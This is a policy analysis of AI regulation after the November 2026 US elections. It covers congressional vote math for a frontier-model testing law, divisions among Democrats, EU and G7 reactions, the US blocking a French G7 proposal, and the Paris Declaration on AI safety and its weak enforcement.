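Before the November 2026 election, the main federal proposal was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on a Senate bill, but a deal seemed far off. After the Democrats won both chambers, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged strong legislation much more likely. It expected Congress to pass a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act early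 in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver.

The likely vote counts support the first half of that forecast better than the second. Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A strong law therefore almost certainly needs Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat, and softer opposition from AI companies, might persuade him to sign.

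The Democrats also have to agree with each other. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that they will split, because they won with many different kinds of candidates and little consensus on AI. It is also not entirely clear what voters want. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice (cited in Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*), but voters angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bills don't necessarily want safety tests for models.

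Even a successful bill would leave the president in charge of tariffs, export controls and diplomacy. In June, Trump's administration cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models without asking Congress. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, responded that countries needed to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that European officials have been cautious since the election because Trump keeps the key powers over trade, technology and foreign policy. Javier Carbonell, an analyst in Brussels, told Europeans not to mistake the election result for "a return to transatlantic normality" and thought that a president blocked at home might become more active abroad.

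A federal testing law might even create new friction with allies. The administration could sign one and then argue that American tests are enough, and that European or British tests of the same models needlessly burden American companies. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in September, when the White House wanted its own officials to examine new models before Britain's institute did.

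### What allied officials make of it

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has used American developments most directly to defend European rules. She spoke to Axios in September 2026 during a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, where Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had just launched the "Carolina Principles", which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. She replied that the differences between Europe and the US were "not so big when we look at it in practice". She said that Europe regulates in advance while American protections often come through court cases, and that US states have hundreds of rules (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

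The US state laws are a reason to keep the AI Act, since they imply that Europe isn't putting itself at a disadvantage. They are probably not Commissioner Virkkunen's own reason for keeping it. The EU wrote its rules for general-purpose models before any of these states acted, and a commissioner under American attack will naturally look for Americans who agree with her.

After the election, EU leaders saw an opening for an international agreement more than a reason to change European law. According to a Financial Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Brussels was renewing its push for a global pact, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance of AI, though it would take time. But the push had begun before the election. In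 the early autumn, Virkkunen had promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance, and the EU was backing an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

That November, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. The incidents are enough to explain this apparently firmer enforcement, even though it came soon after the Democrats' victory.

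The clearest case of American policy slowing allies down came in the G7. France, which chaired the group in 2026, wanted a high-level working group to assess the most advanced models and share information about incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, held ministerial meetings on the plan in September and October, without success. On November 4 she told the French Senate that the Americans would not issue a joint statement with the other six members and had asked them to wait for the results of America's own evaluation, according to *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026), a Greek report based on Politico's reporting. A White House official said the French proposal lacked clearly defined responsibilities and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. Le Hénanff regretted the outcome, said the Europeans would carry on, and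 proposed new talks in December.

Five days after her testimony, Emmanuel Macron gathered a different group. Nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), including four G7 members: France, Britain, Canada and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

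The declaration explicitly builds on the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments, so some of the work of 2023 and 2024 has outlasted American support for it. It also gives a role to the network of institutes that the United States launched, which has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories promise a common way to evaluate frontier models, and the developers among them promise mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training.

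CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked enforcement power, a weakness it shares with the earlier agreements. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no penalty for a company that decides it isn't appropriate. The signatories do commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but in Britain it is still up to the government whether there will be any binding standards.
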